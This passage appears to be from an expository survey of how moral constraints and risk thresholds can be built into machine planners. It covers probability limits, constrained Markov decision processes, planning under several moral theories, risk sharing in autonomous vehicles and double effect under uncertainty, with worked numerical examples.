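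The same difficulty affects planners, because the modeller decides what counts as one action. A trip modelled as 100 actions called "move one metre" passes a 1% limit on the risk of each action, but the same trip modelled as a single action called "drive to the ward" fails, even though the total risk is the same.

Some rules judge each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, and permit some risks while forbidding others. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that any such rule will sometimes give one verdict on acts considered separately and a different verdict on the same acts considered together.

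### Limits on whole plans and on individuals

One fix is to apply the limit on the probability of harm to the whole plan instead of to each step. With a 1% limit, a 100-step plan could allow about 0.01% per step. However, somebody has to decide where the plan begins and ends. A robot that makes one delivery after another could be carrying out a thousand short plans or one long one. If the limit covers its whole working life, the robot will eventually have to stop, even if each delivery carries little risk.

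Huemer makes this objection with criminal trials. Suppose the highest permissible chance of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%. Over a million convictions at that level of risk, the chance of at least one mistake is above 99.99%, so the limit would forbid the whole system. He also asks whose actions count toward the limit. If everyone's count, each new conviction requires stronger evidence than the last. If only the agent's own count, a juror who has already taken a risk in one trial needs stronger evidence in the next. Similarly, a hospital patient might get help from a new robot but not from an identical one that had reached its risk limit.

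Another option is to limit the risk to each person. A million trials could then go ahead as long as no defendant faced too high a risk of wrongful conviction. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and bomb it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting and allows the bombing, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has exactly a 10% chance of dying. A limit per person can still prevent a planner from putting all the risk on one person, but it needs another rule that covers the total risk.

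Lee-Stronach suggests capping the value of lesser goods. Suppose a death counts as −100 and the combined value of all the convenience a plan produces can approach 1 but never reach it. Convenience can then justify a small risk of death, but not a risk above 1% or a certain death. One drawback is that the millionth person's convenience adds almost no value. Another is that the planner can't evaluate actions separately. An action with a benefit of 0.9 and a 0.7% risk of death has a net value of 0.2, but two such actions together have a negative net value, because their combined benefit is below 1 and their expected harm is about 1.4. The planner would have to keep track of which benefits it had already counted.

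A planner can also keep strict priority but ignore very small risks, as Lee-Stronach proposed in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018). Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows that the result then depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. For example, a planner that ignores risks below 1 in 5 million might draw one pill at random from a pile of 10 million painkillers, ten of which are poisoned. If "poisoned" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and the planner considers it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the planner ignores them all. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, the planner ignores every possible outcome.

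Martin Smith proposes ignoring only abnormal outcomes, those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not, however finely we divide the outcomes. This avoids the problem of division, but a Markov decision process represents uncertainty only as probabilities, so the modeller would have to rank the outcomes by abnormality separately.

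Huemer recommends giving up absolute rules. If a harm that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, the same harm with probability p has weight p × W, and small risks add up without any sudden change of verdict. The planner then needs harm and task cost in the same units so that it can trade one against the other.

Setting the limit at 1% rather than 2% also needs a reason. Tarsney derives a limit of 50% for the simplest cases from a weak principle of rational choice, but accepts that this is too lax for grave wrongs such as punishing the innocent. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that engineers often base such limits on the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. That gives a reason for the number, but the reason depends on a prior judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

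### Building the limit into the planner

A constrained Markov decision process maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as harm, below a limit. The limit applies to the whole policy, so small risks from separate actions add up against it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes a similar rule for single acts. The rule discards acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value.

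Limits on expected harm can have odd results. Suppose a fast route takes 20 seconds and has a 2% chance of injuring someone, and a slow route takes 60 seconds and has no risk. Under a limit of 0.01 expected injuries, the fastest permitted policy is to toss a coin between them, which takes 40 seconds on average and exactly meets the limit. Such limits also don't distinguish between a 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of a hundred deaths.

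For irreversible harms, a planner can find the lowest achievable probability of reaching the bad state and then choose the most efficient policy that achieves it. The modeller doesn't have to set a limit on that probability, but avoiding harm again takes strict priority over efficiency, so the robot goes round the block. If the robot doesn't have to complete its task, the safest policy may be never to leave the charging station. The modeller can instead allow any policy within, say, 0.1 percentage points of the minimum, but this means setting a limit again.

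*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) separates the task from the moral principle. The task defines the rewards, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the principle. One version of the principle rules out any policy with a chance of entering a forbidden state, which is Huemer's zero-risk rule. Another allows an expected penalty for neglected duties up to a set limit. The paper calls the reward lost by obeying the principle the "price of morality". If no policy satisfies the principle, the program returns no policy.

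Makarova and Abbas write the moral constraint in a logic of obligation and probability. A typical constraint requires the robot to reach its goal without entering a hazard with a probability of at least 85%. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint and improves it state by state:

1. It calculates the expected reward of the current policy, and the probability of meeting the requirement from each state.
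2. In each state, it keeps only the actions that leave this probability at or above the limit.
3. It switches to the best of these actions if that raises the expected reward, and repeats until nothing changes.

They present a proof that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint and that no change in a single state would improve it, though a better policy may still exist. In a test on a grid with six states, the algorithm settled on an inferior policy. When it chose actions at random 40% of the time, it found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

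The check in step 2, as printed, lets risks accumulate in the way Jackson and Smith described. Suppose the robot has an unavoidable 10% chance of entering the hazard on its way to a junction. From the junction, a slow route always succeeds and a fast one succeeds 86% of the time. The slow policy therefore succeeds 90% of the time overall. The fast route passes the check at the junction, because 86% is above the required 85%, but choosing it lowers the overall rate to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 77%. The program should therefore recalculate the probability from the initial state before it accepts a change.

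### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about outcomes and about which moral theory is right. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which is to imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against a policy only if another policy could have turned out better and there was reason beforehand to expect that it would.

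In one example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, he has to survive two hours until a delivery. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

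A policy's "non-acceptability" is its probability of ending in an outcome that counts against it, added up over the moral theories. Stealing has the higher expected utility, so on a utilitarian theory every outcome in which Hal waits and dies counts against waiting, for a total of 0.84. A theory that bans stealing counts every outcome of stealing against it, for a total of 1. If the theories have different ranks, the lower one can't object to a policy that the higher one prefers. Comparing just these two policies gives the following results:

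| Ranking of the theories | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility above the ban | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Equal | 0.84 | 1 | wait |
| Ban above utility | 0 | 1 | wait |

These figures follow the verbal definition, not the printed formula. The formula counts every objection separately, so a policy could score worse merely because the modeller had split a rival policy's outcomes more finely.

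The planning algorithm first searches for policies that no other policy beats on every theory and on task cost, discarding those that exceed a cost budget. The budget prevents what Kolker and colleagues call a positive moral loop, in which, for example, an investment program keeps giving to charity until its owner is bankrupt. The algorithm then lists everything that could happen under each remaining policy and chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, using task cost to break ties.

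The tests use a longer version of the story, with ten-minute steps, a chance of arrest, and the option of leaving money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's welfare have equal rank, Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. He also steals if his own welfare ranks first, but waits if Carla's does. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal still steals. The ban counts against only some of the outcomes, because Hal may die or be caught before he finds the insulin.

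Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The method also does not account for how much better the alternative would have been, so within one theory, an outcome slightly worse than it might have been counts as much as an equally probable catastrophe.

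### Sharing risk on the road

A self-driving car imposes small risks on several people at once, so its planner can't rule out every action that carries risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. The planner combines five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep risks below an acceptable maximum.

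The principles can conflict, as two invented trajectories show:

| Trajectory | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Trajectory A has the lower total, but B is more equal and better for whoever is at greatest risk. A limit of 6 per person would rule out A, but if the limit is 8, the choice depends on how much weight the modeller gives each principle.

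Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published their code. Simulations can show how a planner distributes the risks it has estimated, but not whether those estimates would be accurate on a real street. None of the five principles distinguishes between a possible injury that would be a means and one that would be a side effect. This matters little in ordinary traffic, because a car hardly ever needs to hit someone to reach its destination.

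### Double effect with uncertain outcomes

Of the conditions of double effect, the proportion condition is the easiest to adapt to uncertainty, because a program can multiply each good and each harm by its probability. Suppose that pulling a lever is certain to kill one man but has only a 10% chance of diverting a trolley from five others. The expected gain is half a life and the expected loss is one, so the plan fails the condition. It would pass if the lever worked more than 20% of the time.

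When harms are only probable, the means test becomes a matter of degree. A program can delete the harm, as Lindner and colleagues do, and compare the probability of reaching the goal with and without it. The probabilities below are invented. The footbridge model treats the man's death and his position on the track as one fact.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance with the harm deleted |
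|---|---|---|
| Switch, with a lever that works 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Footbridge, with a body that stops the trolley 70% of the time | 70% | 0% |
| Bombing a factory, where civilian deaths also frighten the enemy | 65% | 60% |

The first two verdicts are as clear as before. In the third case, the deaths make success slightly more likely, although the raid would probably succeed without them. If the test counts a harm as a means whenever it makes success any more likely, it would forbid many raids that defenders of the doctrine allow. The modeller could require a large increase instead, but would then have to choose another threshold.

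A Markov decision process may not contain enough information for the test. Suppose a robot shoves a guard to get past him. With probability 0.3 he falls and is hurt and the robot gets past, and with probability 0.7 neither happens. When he is hurt, his injury may have cleared the way, or the shove may have cleared the way and separately injured him. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the injury is a means only if it cleared the way. To distinguish the two cases, the modeller has to add a causal model of what happens within the step.

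An absolutist who forbids only intended harm to innocent people still faces the problem of risk, because an agent can be certain that it intends to harm someone and uncertain whether that person is innocent. Huemer raises this objection to the argument that agents can be certain of their own intentions even when they are unsure of the results. He also doubts that people can be so certain, since they may have unconscious intentions. This second objection has less force against a planner with a written goal, but the first still applies.

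Huemer imagines a terror bomber who says he never intended to harm the innocent, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a combatant. To reject this excuse, the doctrine has to forbid intentionally harming people who are probably innocent, and it then needs a threshold for how probable their innocence must be before the prohibition applies. A security robot that may restrain attackers but not bystanders needs the same kind of threshold each time it identifies someone.

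Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely the killer thinks it is that the victim is innocent, and he applies this to intentional killings too. On that view, a fixed label of −1 for "innocent person killed" is morally incomplete, and the planner would also have to record the probability it assigned to the victim's innocence when it acted.
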